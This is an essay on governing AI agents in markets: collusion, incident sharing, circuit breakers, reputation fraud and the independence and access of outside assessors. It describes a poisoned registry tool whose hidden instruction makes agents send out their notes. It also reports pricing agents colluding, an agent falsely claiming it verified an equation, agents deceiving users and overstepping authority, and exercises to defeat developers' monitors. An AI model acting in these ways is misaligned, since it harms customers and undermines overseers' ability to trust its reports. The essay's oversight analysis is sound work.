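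Pricing agents may keep prices high to avoid a price war. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) summarises earlier experiments by Fish and colleagues, in which agents avoided price cuts partly because they expected retaliation. Small changes to the agents' instructions substantially changed the prices. An assessor who tested one seller's agent with one set of rivals would therefore learn little about how it would behave in the next market it entered.

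### Four jobs, and who could do them

To catch the high prices, an operator would need to see every seller's behaviour. Other group failures require a shared testing ground, a channel for warnings and someone with the authority to halt activity. Existing organisations could do all four jobs in a federated setting, where members accept common rules.

| Job | Marketplace | Payment network | Open setting |
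|---|---|---|---|
| See activity across organisations | Operator sees offers, prices and sales | Network sees payments, but not the negotiations before them | No platform sits between the agents |
| Run joint tests | Operator can require them for entry | Network can require them of banks and merchants | Only volunteers take part |
| Share incidents | Operator can require reports and warn members | Network can do the same | Warnings reach only those who join |
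| Halt activity | Operator can suspend sellers | Network and banks can decline payments | Each deployer can stop only its own agents |

The monitor would look for patterns that no single company can see, such as synchronised price changes or bids that reinforce one another. A marketplace that charges a percentage of each sale may have little reason to act on these patterns, because it can earn more when prices rise, at least until shoppers leave. Its members or a competition authority should therefore be able to check its monitoring.

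In a joint test, rivals would enter their agents in a copy of the marketplace where no real money changes hands. Without a joint test, a company can build imitations of its rivals' agents, but Reid and colleagues consider this less reliable because the company has to guess how its rivals designed them. Joint tests can't cover everything either, so monitoring has to catch what they miss. Four models can fill four sellers' places in 35 combinations, and ten models in 715, not counting changes to their instructions.

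Incident sharing between members has a different purpose from legally required reports. A regulator may want a full account within days, while another deployer needs to know within minutes which tool to block. Reid and colleagues find that companies discover problems internally but systematically fail to share them. A marketplace could make sharing a condition of membership.

The power to halt agents' activity matters because instructions alone may not change their behaviour. *Institutional AI* (2026) compared simulated markets with no rules, markets where the agents' instructions banned collusion, and markets where an outside system enforced the rules during trading. Outside enforcement reduced collusion compared with the other two conditions. Lee reports that the written ban did not reduce collusion, and that the experiment covered six pairings of models, with 90 runs under each condition.

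Nobody in an open setting has the authority to make strangers join a test, share their records or stop their agents. A company might volunteer to monitor the agents, but it would see only what others chose to send it.

### A poisoned tool spreads

Many agents find tools through public registries. Reid and colleagues describe a popular community-run server that offers tools such as a translation service. An attacker could submit a routine-looking update to that service. The service would still translate correctly, but its output would now contain an instruction for the agent to send a copy of its working notes to an outside address.

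The registry's volunteers could see the change if they reviewed updates before publishing them, and their terms of use would normally let them reject it. A digital signature would expose an impostor, but not an attacker who had taken over the publisher's account.

By 10 a.m. agents at a dozen companies have used the tool. Each company could notice its own agent contacting a strange address and disconnect the agent without anyone's permission. According to Blycha and colleagues, a platform that NVIDIA launched in September 2026 can automatically quarantine an agent that tries to leave its sandbox, a restricted environment. But each company sees only one odd request and may take it for a minor fault.

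By noon some agents have copied the instruction into summaries for suppliers' agents, so a supplier that has never used the registry gains nothing by blocking the tool. The sender and recipient each hold half the record. Either can cut the connection, but their contract may make whoever cuts it liable for late orders. Confidentiality and data protection duties may also limit which messages they can show each other.

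By evening, agents in dozens of organisations are following the instruction, and most of these organisations have never dealt with one another. The volunteers can remove the tool, and perhaps list who called it, but the instruction would remain in messages and agents' memories. To stop it everywhere, cloud providers, agent platforms and marketplaces would have to block the same text at about the same time. Reid and colleagues point out that such operators have no forum for coordinating and no legal cover for acting jointly. It is also unclear what would protect an operator that halted activity for everyone from claims over the interruption. American courts have let companies seize web addresses that criminals used to control hijacked computers, but preparing such a case takes much more than a few hours.

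The first step of this attack is already common. Reid and colleagues cite researchers who found 506 attempts to plant instructions for other agents on Moltbook, the social network for agents, within 72 hours. Many of these attempts may have failed.

Failing to act also carries legal risk. On 16 November 2026 California sued OpenAI over several alleged cyberattacks involving its models and agents, including the July break-in at Hugging Face. Blycha and colleagues report that the state accuses OpenAI of developing and testing highly capable models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. These are allegations, but operators may soon have to consider that they could be sued for monitoring too little as well as for halting too much.

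### Precedents from finance and cybersecurity

Stock exchanges have used circuit breakers since the late 1980s. In the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, American share prices plunged and largely recovered within about half an hour. Reid and colleagues put the temporary loss at roughly $1 trillion and say automated trading contributed to the crash. The market-wide circuit breaker didn't trigger, because it required a 10% fall and the market fell about 9%. But the Chicago Mercantile Exchange automatically paused trading in one important futures contract for five seconds, which helped bring back buyers, and the price began to recover.

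The pause worked on a market that one exchange controlled. The New York Stock Exchange also slowed trading in some shares that day, but other exchanges carried on trading, and some traders complained that this sent orders to venues with few buyers. A halt on one agent marketplace could likewise push the agents to another. The exchanges later cancelled thousands of trades made at absurd prices. Agents' transactions would be harder to reverse if the agents had already sent goods or disclosed data.

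A trading halt can make a panic worse, as China found in January 2016. Its new rule paused trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and closed the market for the day after a 7% fall. The market closed early on two of the rule's first four days, apparently in part because investors rushed to sell before the next threshold. Regulators then suspended the rule.

Computer emergency response teams are a better model for responding to the poisoned tool, because they work across organisations that have no contracts with each other. The first opened at Carnegie Mellon University in 1988, after a self-copying program disrupted thousands of computers. Hundreds of teams now exchange warnings. Such a team could collect the dozen odd requests, recognise their common source and tell everyone what to block.

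Most teams can advise but can't order anyone to disconnect. Their work also depends on companies feeling safe sharing information. A 2015 American law protects companies from lawsuits over sharing certain information about cyber threats, but Congress gave it an expiry date and let it lapse for about six weeks in autumn 2025. The law doesn't authorise anyone to shut down another company's systems.

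Clearing houses can both monitor their members and intervene. A clearing house steps between the two sides of a financial trade, so each side deals with it instead of the other. It therefore sees each member's total commitments, demands a deposit to cover possible losses, and can take over a failing member's trades. When Lehman Brothers collapsed in 2008, the London clearing house LCH closed out the bank's $9 trillion portfolio of interest-rate contracts without using other members' money.

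A clearing house for agents could stop a procurement agent from committing the same $20,000 budget to two sellers. It would be much less useful for harms with no price agreed in advance, such as a false police tip. It would also become a single point of failure, since every member would depend on its records and solvency.

### Reputation, and one party with many identities

If nobody vouches for a stranger, an agent could consult a reputation system, which collects reports about how others have behaved. Sellers who could lose a good reputation have a reason to be honest even when no one can punish them directly.

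Suppose a seller's agent has ten genuine reviews, four of them favourable. Its owner registers 90 extra identities and uses each one to buy from the seller and leave a favourable review. The share of favourable reviews rises from 40% to 94%. The owner gets back everything except the fees, so if fees are $5 per purchase, the fraud costs $450. Security researchers call this a Sybil attack. The owner can also escape a bad record by abandoning the identity and registering a new one.

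The system can discard the 90 reviews if it can trace the identities to one principal. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) discusses "proof of personhood", a credential showing that a unique human stands behind an account. The evidence might be an iris scan or a network of people who vouch for one another. This would make false identities more expensive, although people could still sell their credentials. A rule of one agent per person would be too strict, since a retailer may honestly run hundreds. Reputation systems instead need a record of which agents share an owner.

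Genuine reviews can also mislead. *The Comprehension-Gated Agent Economy* (2026) warns that an agent with high ratings on easy tasks may fail on hard ones. An agent could also complete fifty small orders honestly and cheat on the first large one. Reid and colleagues add that language models tend to give praise too much weight when they summarise reports about others. Reid's team knows of no working system that both resists false identities and corrects for this bias.

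### A market designed for oversight

Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), nearly all of them at Google DeepMind, argue in *Distributional AGI Safety* that designers should build these protections into the markets where agents trade. Besides fraud and high prices, they are concerned that artificial general intelligence, the ability to do any task that humans routinely do, might first appear in a network of specialised agents that delegate work to one another. Testing each agent separately could miss this for the same reason it misses collusion.

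One proposal has four layers of defence: market design, minimum safety standards for each agent, active monitoring, and outside regulation. Circuit breakers belong to the first layer and would respond to warning signs such as a sudden increase in transactions between agents. A mild response would raise fees or limit how often particular agents can make requests. The most severe response would pause all non-essential activity until somebody had classified the problem.

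Agents would also deposit a bond before taking on high-stakes work, and forfeit it if an independent AI overseer found that they had acted maliciously or negligently. Like a clearing house's deposit, the bond makes money available before anything goes wrong, so a victim doesn't have to find an owner who can pay.

*Virtual Agent Economies* adds a way to contain failures. It describes a "sandbox economy" of linked markets in which agents trade. The paper treats this economy's permeability, or how easily trouble can pass between it and the human economy, as the main design choice. For example, a separate currency for agents could slow the spread of a crash. Automated overseers would watch the market and flag anomalies. A second automated tier could place temporary holds on accounts or transactions while it gathered evidence, and human experts would decide the hardest cases.

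These are designs, and many of the components don't exist yet. Tomašev and colleagues recommend trying them first in small supervised pilots, such as managing a university campus's energy grid or a city's delivery vehicles. That seems wise, because one layer can make up for another's failure only if the two fail for different reasons. An AI overseer built on the same model as the agents it watches may be fooled by the same trick.

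The proposal to hide some triggers is more controversial. Tomašev and colleagues expect agents to learn any fixed threshold and stay just below it, and China's experience suggests that published thresholds can also start a rush. But a business can't comply with a rule it doesn't know, and secrecy would make it easier for an operator to shut out competitors. The operator could publish the kinds of behaviour that lead to a halt, keep the exact thresholds secret, and show them to an independent reviewer after a halt.

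The designs are much better suited to a marketplace that controls entry than to the open internet, where agents can trade without joining. A central operator strong enough to enforce the rules would also be an attractive target for takeover. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that powerful people, or the agents themselves, might seize the controls and disable them or turn them against others. They want several independent bodies to have the authority to investigate and intervene. This would reduce the danger but could slow the response to an emergency.

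### Secrets, false alarms and harmful halts

Some kinds of monitoring require more private information than others. An operator can look for suspicious pricing using prices that any shopper can see. To trace the poisoned instruction, it would have to read messages between agents, which may contain customers' addresses, planned purchases or the most a buyer is willing to pay. It makes sense to limit routine monitoring to the less revealing data and open messages only when there is evidence of a particular incident.

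An agent can use a cryptographic technique called a zero-knowledge proof to show that it has enough money for a purchase without revealing its budget. The same technique can stop observers from linking an agent's transactions, but this also hides the patterns a monitor needs to see.

Shared data could cause the harm the monitor is supposed to detect. In Keppo and colleagues' experiment, prices rose much further when both sellers had good market data than when only one did. A marketplace that collected every seller's plans and sent the sellers detailed reports might therefore help them keep prices high. The monitor should collect information from competitors without passing it between them.

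False alarms will be common because serious group failures are rare. Suppose a marketplace screens 10,000 groups of sellers, ten of which are colluding. If the screen catches 90% of the colluding groups and wrongly flags 1% of the others, it will find nine real cases and about 100 false ones. Automatic suspensions would be wrong more than nine times out of ten, while investigations would do much less harm to the innocent sellers.

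How quickly an operator should act depends on how fast the harm grows. High prices cost customers a little more each day, so a marketplace can take a week to investigate. But if the poisoned instruction starts in two organisations and doubles its reach every half-hour, it will be in 64 after two and a half hours. The operator can then reasonably block the tool before investigating, because even if the alarm proves false, losing a translation service for an hour does limited damage.

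A halt to all activity is much harder to justify. It would stop agents that order medicine as well as those that compare hotel prices, and an attacker might trigger it to shut down a competitor or a whole market. Restarting is risky too, since thousands of agents may try to clear their backlogs at once. Tomašev and colleagues call for procedures to resume activity safely when a halt proves unwarranted. An operator could rehearse these procedures in joint tests, bring agents back in small groups, and agree in advance who will compensate any businesses it stops by mistake.

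## Can an assessor be independent of the company it assesses?

Most of the institutions described so far depend on an assessor to examine an agent, or the company behind it, and report honestly. Under the White House accord and most versions of licensed verification, the company under review chooses and pays the assessor. People disagree about whether rules can keep such an assessor honest or whether someone else has to choose and pay them.

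The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for the largest developers, expects developers to decide when to bring in outside assessors and how deeply to involve them. This is partly reasonable, since a developer knows when a model is ready to test and which skills the test requires. AI Frontiers considers the same arrangement the main flaw in licensed verification and would rely on insurers instead. Others would keep the company as the customer but add rules on conflicts of interest, accreditation and oversight.

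Connecticut may provide an early test. Its AI law, enacted in spring 2026, creates a pilot in which the state's consumer protection department may approve up to five private verifiers. Their certificates would help companies in court without fully shielding them from liability.

### Competition serves whoever does the choosing

Suppose half of all refund agents have a serious fault. A careful assessor charges $40,000 and catches 90% of these faults, while a quick one charges $15,000 and catches 30%. The boot retailer doesn't know whether its agent is faulty, but wants a certificate to show customers. The agent has a 55% chance of passing with the careful assessor and an 85% chance with the quick one. The quick assessor is cheaper and more likely to issue the certificate, so the careful one must lower its standards or lose business.

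Now suppose a card network chooses the assessor, because it has to cover shoppers' losses. About 9% of the agents that pass the careful assessor's test are faulty, compared with 41% of those that pass the quick assessor's. If the losses are large enough, the network will pay the extra $25,000, and the quick assessor will have to improve.

Companies sometimes want strict tests. A retailer losing money to fraudulent refunds has good reason to hire the best tester it can find and keep the results private. Its incentives change when it needs a favourable report to show somebody else. An assessor's reputation can help, but only if the people who read its reports eventually learn which ones were wrong.

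### Job offers, rival investors and future access

An assessor can also have ties to a company besides fees. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations, has published a standard for independent evaluations, AEF-1. Bak-Coleman (2026) argues in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* that the standard is full of loopholes. AEF-1's checklist covers staff who work for the developer or a direct competitor during the evaluation, but not recent jobs, past consulting or pending job offers. By comparison, the scientific journal PNAS treats competing interests from the previous 48 months as relevant.

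Bak-Coleman cites an assessment of Anthropic by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. One evaluator was discussing a job with Anthropic, but the correct answer to the checklist's question about simultaneous employment was still "No". METR disclosed the talks anyway. A less open assessor could have completed the checklist without mentioning them, although AEF-1 also has a general requirement to disclose potential conflicts.

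Funding from a developer's competitor creates a different problem, because the competitor may want harsh findings. AEF-1 rules out financial control by the developer under review but doesn't expressly rule out control by its competitors. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025, and in November 2026 OpenAI announced that Goodfire would be one of its assessors. If Anthropic still holds its stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it but wouldn't bar the assessment. The public announcements don't indicate whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire.

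Assessors may also fear that a developer won't invite them back. In a discussion of *Notes on axes of variation in third party risk assessment*, a contributor from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, wrote that losing official relationships with developers would be "a bummer" but wouldn't threaten Redwood's existence. But Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* warns that many assessors are small and could easily become financially dependent on the companies they assess.

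None of these examples shows that a conflict changed a finding. To show that, somebody would have to compare assessors' reports with the truth.

### The Gujarat experiment

Researchers made that comparison for factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996 the state had required highly polluting plants to hire a private auditor, who measured their pollution three times a year and reported to the regulator. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and auditors could lose their certification for filing a false report. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit, which was often less than the cost of taking the measurements.

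Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different system. They took 473 plants in two industrial regions and randomly placed about half of them in the new system for 2009 and 2010. It made four changes:

1. The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random.
2. A central pool paid each auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
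3. Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, auditors' pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

The other plants still chose and paid their own auditors. Near the end of the second year, the researchers repeated readings at some of these plants too, without telling the auditors that this might happen.

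The old system was largely corrupt. For particulates, such as soot, auditors reported 93% of plants as within the legal limit, but 59% of the repeat readings were above it. Auditors also reported a suspicious 73% of plants as just under the limit (between 75% and 100% of it), while the repeat readings put only 19% there.

Across all pollutants, 29% of the readings under the old system falsely showed that a plant complied. The new system reduced these false readings by about 80%. Average pollution then fell by 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary), presumably because plants expected the regulator to receive accurate reports. The dirtiest plants made the largest cuts.

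Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more truthfully at plants in the new one, so the improvement didn't come only from recruiting more honest firms. The experiment can't show which of the four changes mattered most, because the researchers introduced them together. They argue that each change supports the others. For example, if plants can still choose their auditors, auditors still benefit from a reputation for leniency, even when someone repeats a few of their readings.

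More frequent government inspections seem to have achieved less. *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013), a policy report, describes a parallel trial that raised inspections from roughly two to four per plant each year. Inspectors cited more violations, but a preliminary analysis found no significant fall in pollution.

### From chimneys to agents

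The incentives in Gujarat closely resemble those facing an AI assessor, but an agent's behaviour is harder to remeasure than a chimney's emissions. An engineer can return to the chimney ten days later, repeat the measurement and compare the result with the same legal limit. By then, an agent may be running on a new model. Its behaviour can also vary between runs, and for many risks there is no agreed limit.

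Some claims about agents are as easy to recheck as a reading of a chimney's emissions. A second assessor could confirm that the retailer's software blocks refunds above $200, or rerun the same test disputes on a saved copy of the agent, and this could cost less than sampling a chimney. Estimates of rare disasters are much harder to recheck, because two honest assessors can disagree about them.

An AI assessor can also mislead by leaving the riskiest agents out of its tests. Repeating those tests would only confirm the results, so the overseer would also have to review which agents the assessor tested.

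Repeat checks also work best when each assessor writes many reports. If an auditor falsifies ten reports and each has a 20% chance of a repeat check, the chance that none is rechecked is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. An assessor of frontier developers might write only three reports a year. If it falsified all three, the chance that none is rechecked would be 0.8³, or about 51%. To have a 90% chance of rechecking at least one of the three, the overseer would need to recheck more than half of all reports.

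Random assignment also needs many assessors. The Gujarat experiment had 42 audit firms in its first year. If only three firms can assess a frontier developer, each will expect to be assigned to the same developer again soon and may try to stay on good terms with it.

Finally, the regulator in Gujarat often punished plants. In the year before the study, about 10% of them had their utilities disconnected at least once. A truthful report about an AI company will have less effect if nobody who reads it can penalize the company.

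### Lessons from credit ratings

Credit rating agencies estimate how likely borrowers are to repay their debts. Investors originally paid for the ratings, but since the 1970s the borrowers have usually paid. In the years before the 2008 financial crisis, the agencies gave their highest rating to thousands of securities backed by American mortgages. The US government's Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission found that 83% of the mortgage securities that Moody's gave that rating in 2006 were later downgraded.

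Poor forecasts of house prices explain some of those mistakes, but who pays the agency also seems to matter. In a study cited by Duflo and colleagues, Strobl and Xia compared ratings of the same companies from two agencies, one paid by borrowers and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the borrower-paid agency probably had more business at stake.

In 2008 New York's attorney general persuaded the rating agencies to charge borrowers upfront, which made it harder for a borrower to withhold payment after seeing a poor rating. Congress considered going further, and the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 told the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, to study a system in which an independent board would assign the agencies. The SEC published its study in 2012 but never introduced the system. Random assignment may therefore be harder politically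 than practically, since the agencies and their customers both had reasons to keep the existing arrangement.

### Company accounts after Enron

The energy company Enron collapsed in December 2001 after hiding large debts. In 2000 it paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other services. A critical audit would have put both payments at risk.

Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. Companies still pay their auditors, but the power to hire them moved from the managers whose accounts they check to a committee of independent directors. The act stopped auditors from selling many consulting services to companies they audit. It also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a nonprofit that inspects audit firms and can fine them or bar them from auditing public companies. Public companies and brokers fund it through a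 compulsory fee, and the SEC supervises it. Three former SEC chairmen had also called for companies to change auditors regularly, but Congress left this out.

In its 2024 inspections, the PCAOB still found that auditors hadn't gathered enough evidence to support their opinion in 39% of the audits it reviewed. The board deliberately picks many risky audits, so the rate for all audits is probably lower. There was no comparable public inspection before 2002, so the figure doesn't show that the reforms failed. But it suggests that a licensed, well-paid profession with a long history still needs somebody to check its work.

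The overseer has its own conflicts of interest. The accounting firm KPMG hired people from the PCAOB, which oversees auditors in the US, and used leaked lists of planned inspections to review the listed audits before the inspectors arrived. The SEC fined KPMG $50 million in 2019. An overseer of AI assessors would need rules on job offers from the firms it inspects, and would have to keep its inspection plans secret from them.

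### Seven remedies and their costs

| Remedy | Failure it prevents | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled fees | An assessor softens its findings to keep a paying customer | Somebody must set fees and make companies contribute |
| Random assignment | A company shops for a lenient assessor | The assessor may lack the right expertise or know little about the system |
| Limits on consulting work | An assessor reviews its own advice or protects a larger contract | Companies lose useful advisers, and assessors lose income |
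| Accreditation | An unqualified firm carries out the assessment | New firms find it harder to enter, and the requirements may go out of date |
| Published scope and findings | Customers mistake a narrow test for a general endorsement | Reports may reveal trade secrets or help attackers |
| Protection from retaliation | An assessor stays silent for fear of a lawsuit or loss of access | Careless or malicious assessors may also gain protection |
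| Oversight of assessors | Accredited firms do poor work without anyone noticing | It takes scarce experts away from the assessments themselves |

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes combining several of these remedies in a federal clearinghouse, which would accredit auditors, collect fees from the industry and assign auditors to audits, under direct government oversight. Companies wouldn't choose their auditors, so auditors would have less reason to please them. But the fee would be optional, so a company that expected a bad result could stay out unless its customers or the law required it to join.

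The clearinghouse could assign assessors at random from a shortlist of firms with the right skills. A firm that understands payment systems could then check the retailer's agent without the retailer having any say in the choice. The retailer might be allowed to object to a direct competitor, but it should have to give a reason, or it could use objections to choose its assessor.

Limits on consulting are meant to stop assessors from marking their own work. Desai gives the example of a firm that helps design a developer's safety controls and later evaluates them. If it finds a serious flaw, it has to criticise its own advice. A simple rule could make a firm choose between advising and assessing each client.

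Accreditation is probably the easiest remedy to overrate. The auditors in Gujarat and those who approved Enron's accounts were all certified. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Going pro* (2025) describes AI assurance as fragmented and largely ad hoc, so common qualifications would help customers identify competent assessors, but they wouldn't remove those assessors' reasons to be lenient.

Even an honest assessor may have agreed to examine the wrong thing, a separate problem that publishing the scope of an assessment addresses. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) describes eight factors that outside assessment needs to be effective. It warns that a poorly designed scheme could miss the most important sources of risk, neglect the harms that affect people most, or protect AI companies more than the public.

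A 2021 New York City law requires audits of AI hiring tools but seems too narrow to have changed employers' behaviour much. The law applies only to tools that largely replace or outweigh human judgement, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs do. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) examined 391 employers and found published audits from only 18. The study couldn't determine how many of the others were breaking the law, because an employer that considers its tool exempt doesn't have to publish anything. A scheme for agents should therefore make companies publish their reasons for claiming an exemption as well as the scope of any assessment.

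Protection from retaliation would help both the researchers a company hires and those it doesn't. Participants in a workshop described by Princeton CITP called for legal protection for outside evaluators. The law could protect someone who tests an agent responsibly and reports a fault, but it would be harder to stop a developer from quietly choosing another assessor next time. Random assignment addresses that problem better than a right to sue, because the developer no longer chooses the assessor.

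### Would strict rules leave anyone to do the work?

A practical objection to strict independence rules is that few people can assess an advanced agent, and many of them learned how by working for AI companies. The rules could exclude the best candidates and leave the work to people who don't understand agents.

The UK has many AI assurance companies, but third-party firms make up a relatively small part of the market. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) counted more than 524 companies in the market, which contributed about £1 billion to the economy in 2024. The roadmap identified four obstacles to the growth of third-party firms: quality, skills, access to information and innovation.

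These obstacles reinforce one another. Customers can't easily recognise good work without quality standards, so firms have less reason to pay for skilled staff. Even skilled assessors can't do good work if companies withhold the evidence. In its roadmap, the government planned a group of experts to develop professional standards and an £11 million fund for new assurance methods, with applications due to open in spring 2026. That government left office later that year, so any longer-term reforms depend on its successor.

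A narrower rule on independence can leave more assessors eligible. Suppose a country has 60 qualified assessors, 40 of whom have recently worked for one of four developers, ten at each. A ban on anyone with recent industry ties would leave 20. A rule that people may not assess their own former employer would leave 50 for each developer. Thirty of those 50 would have worked for a competitor, so they would have to sell any shares in it and disclose the connection.

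interface, a European think tank, suggests a way to deal with real shortages. Outside assessment would be the default, and a developer would be exempt only if it had searched for four weeks without finding a qualified assessor. It also wants governments to support the market with grants and competitions. The exemption would keep a shortage from blocking every release, but a developer could abuse it by demanding unusual qualifications or offering too little money. An independent body should therefore approve the job description and fee before the search begins, and decide afterwards whether the applicants were really unqualified.

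The easiest rules to adopt need hardly any additional experts. Assessors could disclose their ties from the past four years, publish the scope of their work and refuse to discuss jobs with a company while assessing it. Repeat checks need more people, but an overseer could start with claims that software can easily retest, such as the retailer's refund limit. Random assignment of frontier assessors may have to wait until there are more than a handful of them. Far more firms could assess ordinary agents like the retailer's, so a card network or marketplace could start assigning those assessors at random much sooner.

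## What an outside assessor must see, and what its tests can prove

An assessor with no ties to a company can still reach the wrong conclusion if it sees too little of the agent or infers too much from its own tests. Brundage and colleagues report that most outside assessments have relied on public information and public products. In autumn 2026, some of the largest developers promised assessors much deeper access, and METR, a nonprofit evaluator, has published the first results.

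### Four kinds of access

Suppose a card network wants to know how often the boot retailer's agent refuses valid claims. Its assessor could begin by buying boots and returning them, as an ordinary shopper would. One wrongful refusal would prove that the fault exists, but measuring how common it is would take hundreds of purchases and returns.

With a private copy of the agent, connected to simulated orders and payments, the assessor could test it on thousands of disputes overnight. It could also attempt frauds that would be illegal against the live system. The developer might give the assessor access to the model itself, including its written reasoning and versions from earlier in training. This would help the assessor tell whether a fault comes from the model or from the retailer's instructions. The retailer could also share its logs and let the assessor interview staff.

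| The assessor can | It can establish | It still has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Use the public product | That a fault exists, if it finds one | That it has seen typical behaviour |
| Test a private copy with its tools | How often the copy fails on chosen tasks | That the copy matches the live agent |
| Examine the model, its reasoning and earlier versions | When in training a fault appeared | That staff use the model as they describe |
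| Read internal logs and interview staff | What the agent did, and whether anybody responded | That the records are complete |

Internal records matter partly because finished work does not always show how an agent produced it. In 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol edited a research draft to say that it had computed and verified an equation. The script behind the draft had assigned the expected answer instead of computing it, and nobody could have learned this from the draft alone.

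Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which grade audits by how much the auditor has to take on trust. At AAL-1, which they describe as the peak of current practice, the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides and can draw conclusions mainly about one system. AAL-2 requires more non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements and a broader look at the organisation. At AAL-4 the auditor could rule out any significant deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a baseline for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers, and they consider AAL-3 and AAL-4 not yet feasible. Even a thorough audit today can therefore fail to detect deliberate deception by the company.

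The access an assessor needs also depends on the claim it is checking. Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) concerns scheming, in which an AI covertly pursues goals that its developer didn't intend. Apollo, an organisation that tests models for this behaviour, wants developers to be able to make four claims about attempts to subvert their control:

1. Training didn't reward subversion.
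2. Strong tests suggest that the model has no tendency towards it.
3. The model never attempted it while the company used it internally.
4. The company would detect subversive reasoning.

An assessor with a copy of the finished model could check only the second claim thoroughly. The assessor would also need training records to check the first, internal transcripts to check the third, and access to the company's monitors and the model's reasoning to check the fourth.

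### METR's two-step assessment

METR published its own approach on 14 October 2026. The assessor first surveys the record of how a company's models have misbehaved, then tests whether that record understates the risk. METR asks for internal transcripts, earlier versions of the model and enough capacity to feed a model about 400 million tokens a minute. (A token is a word or part of a word.)

Developers already publish some of the record. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, released in September 2026, came with six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour from the previous six months. But OpenAI selected those cases, and an assessor with the transcripts could look for others.

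METR's request for 400 million tokens a minute is reasonable given how much there is to read. Anthropic searched 481 million transcripts to find the four incidents in which its models broke into real systems. If each transcript averaged 10,000 tokens, an assessor could read them all at that rate in a little over eight days. Reading a random 1% sample would take about two hours, but the sample would have only a 4% chance of including any of the four incidents.

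People can't read at that speed, so AI models have to do most of the reading. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* describes one method. Claude Opus 5 judged transcripts against written criteria, such as whether an agent had led its user to believe that work was more complete than the evidence supported. GPT-5.6 Sol then reviewed the cases marked severe, and had to write the best argument that the misbehaviour was absent before deciding whether to overturn the judgment. People examined the disagreements to improve the criteria. This should reduce false accusations, but it does less to reduce missed cases, because the second model saw only what the first had flagged.

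METR's second step addresses what the search missed. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* includes 25 cases that involve both deception and an agent overstepping its authority. In five of them, the agent took steps that could have fooled its user even on closer review. No agent in the 25 cases effectively disabled a monitor or erased evidence from its logs, so METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught every case if companies had applied it. However, an agent that successfully erased the evidence would probably not appear in the catalogue.

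An assessor can investigate this by attacking the monitoring. METR's *Updates* describe two such exercises. In March 2026 METR reported that one of its employees had spent three weeks trying to defeat some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and had found several new vulnerabilities. In October it reported that a METR employee and a Redwood Research employee had spent three weeks on OpenAI's monitoring system and had also found a number of vulnerabilities. These results show that a clean record from either system was weaker evidence than the company might have supposed, although they don't show that an agent had exploited the weaknesses.

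METR wants independent investigators to establish why a model involved in a serious incident acted as it did. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that this would include running the models involved and analysing their training data.

### What the Anthropic pilot has produced

On 15 October, the day after METR published its approach, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the aim is to close the gap between what evaluators and the company understand about its systems. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees received Anthropic equipment, workspace and access to internal tools, and that Anthropic kept the right to require redactions of some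 sensitive findings.

On 5 November METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, based on extensive non-public data. Although it examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research rather than whether deployed agents behave as claimed, it is a useful test of the terms for outside assessment. METR could freely state its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other AI developers move faster.

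METR also had the right to disclose that material had been redacted and whether its findings depended on it, and it published a table of the evidence it could and couldn't discuss. This is much better than a report that omits evidence without saying so. But METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so readers can see where METR used its judgement but can't check whether that judgement was sound.

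Despite its access, METR only partly endorsed the company's view. In its companion *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low catastrophic risk, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed an early-warning threshold.

METR has worked under at least two other sets of terms in 2026. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR tested internal models at four developers. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) of METR reviewed another section of Anthropic's risk report under an older agreement.

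| Assessment | What METR saw | The company's control over publication |
|---|---|---|
| Four developers, February–March | Internal models with their reasoning, and other non-public evidence | Could withhold non-public evidence but not edit the report |
| Anthropic's report on misalignment, October | Only the company's internal report | Could veto or redact the review, but made no redactions |
| AI research at Anthropic, November | The private risk report and extensive non-public data | Could redact non-public information, and removed most of the key evidence |

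The company with the broadest veto didn't use it, probably because the review was light and contained little worth hiding. Deeper access produces better-informed conclusions, but outsiders may be able to check less of the reasoning behind them.

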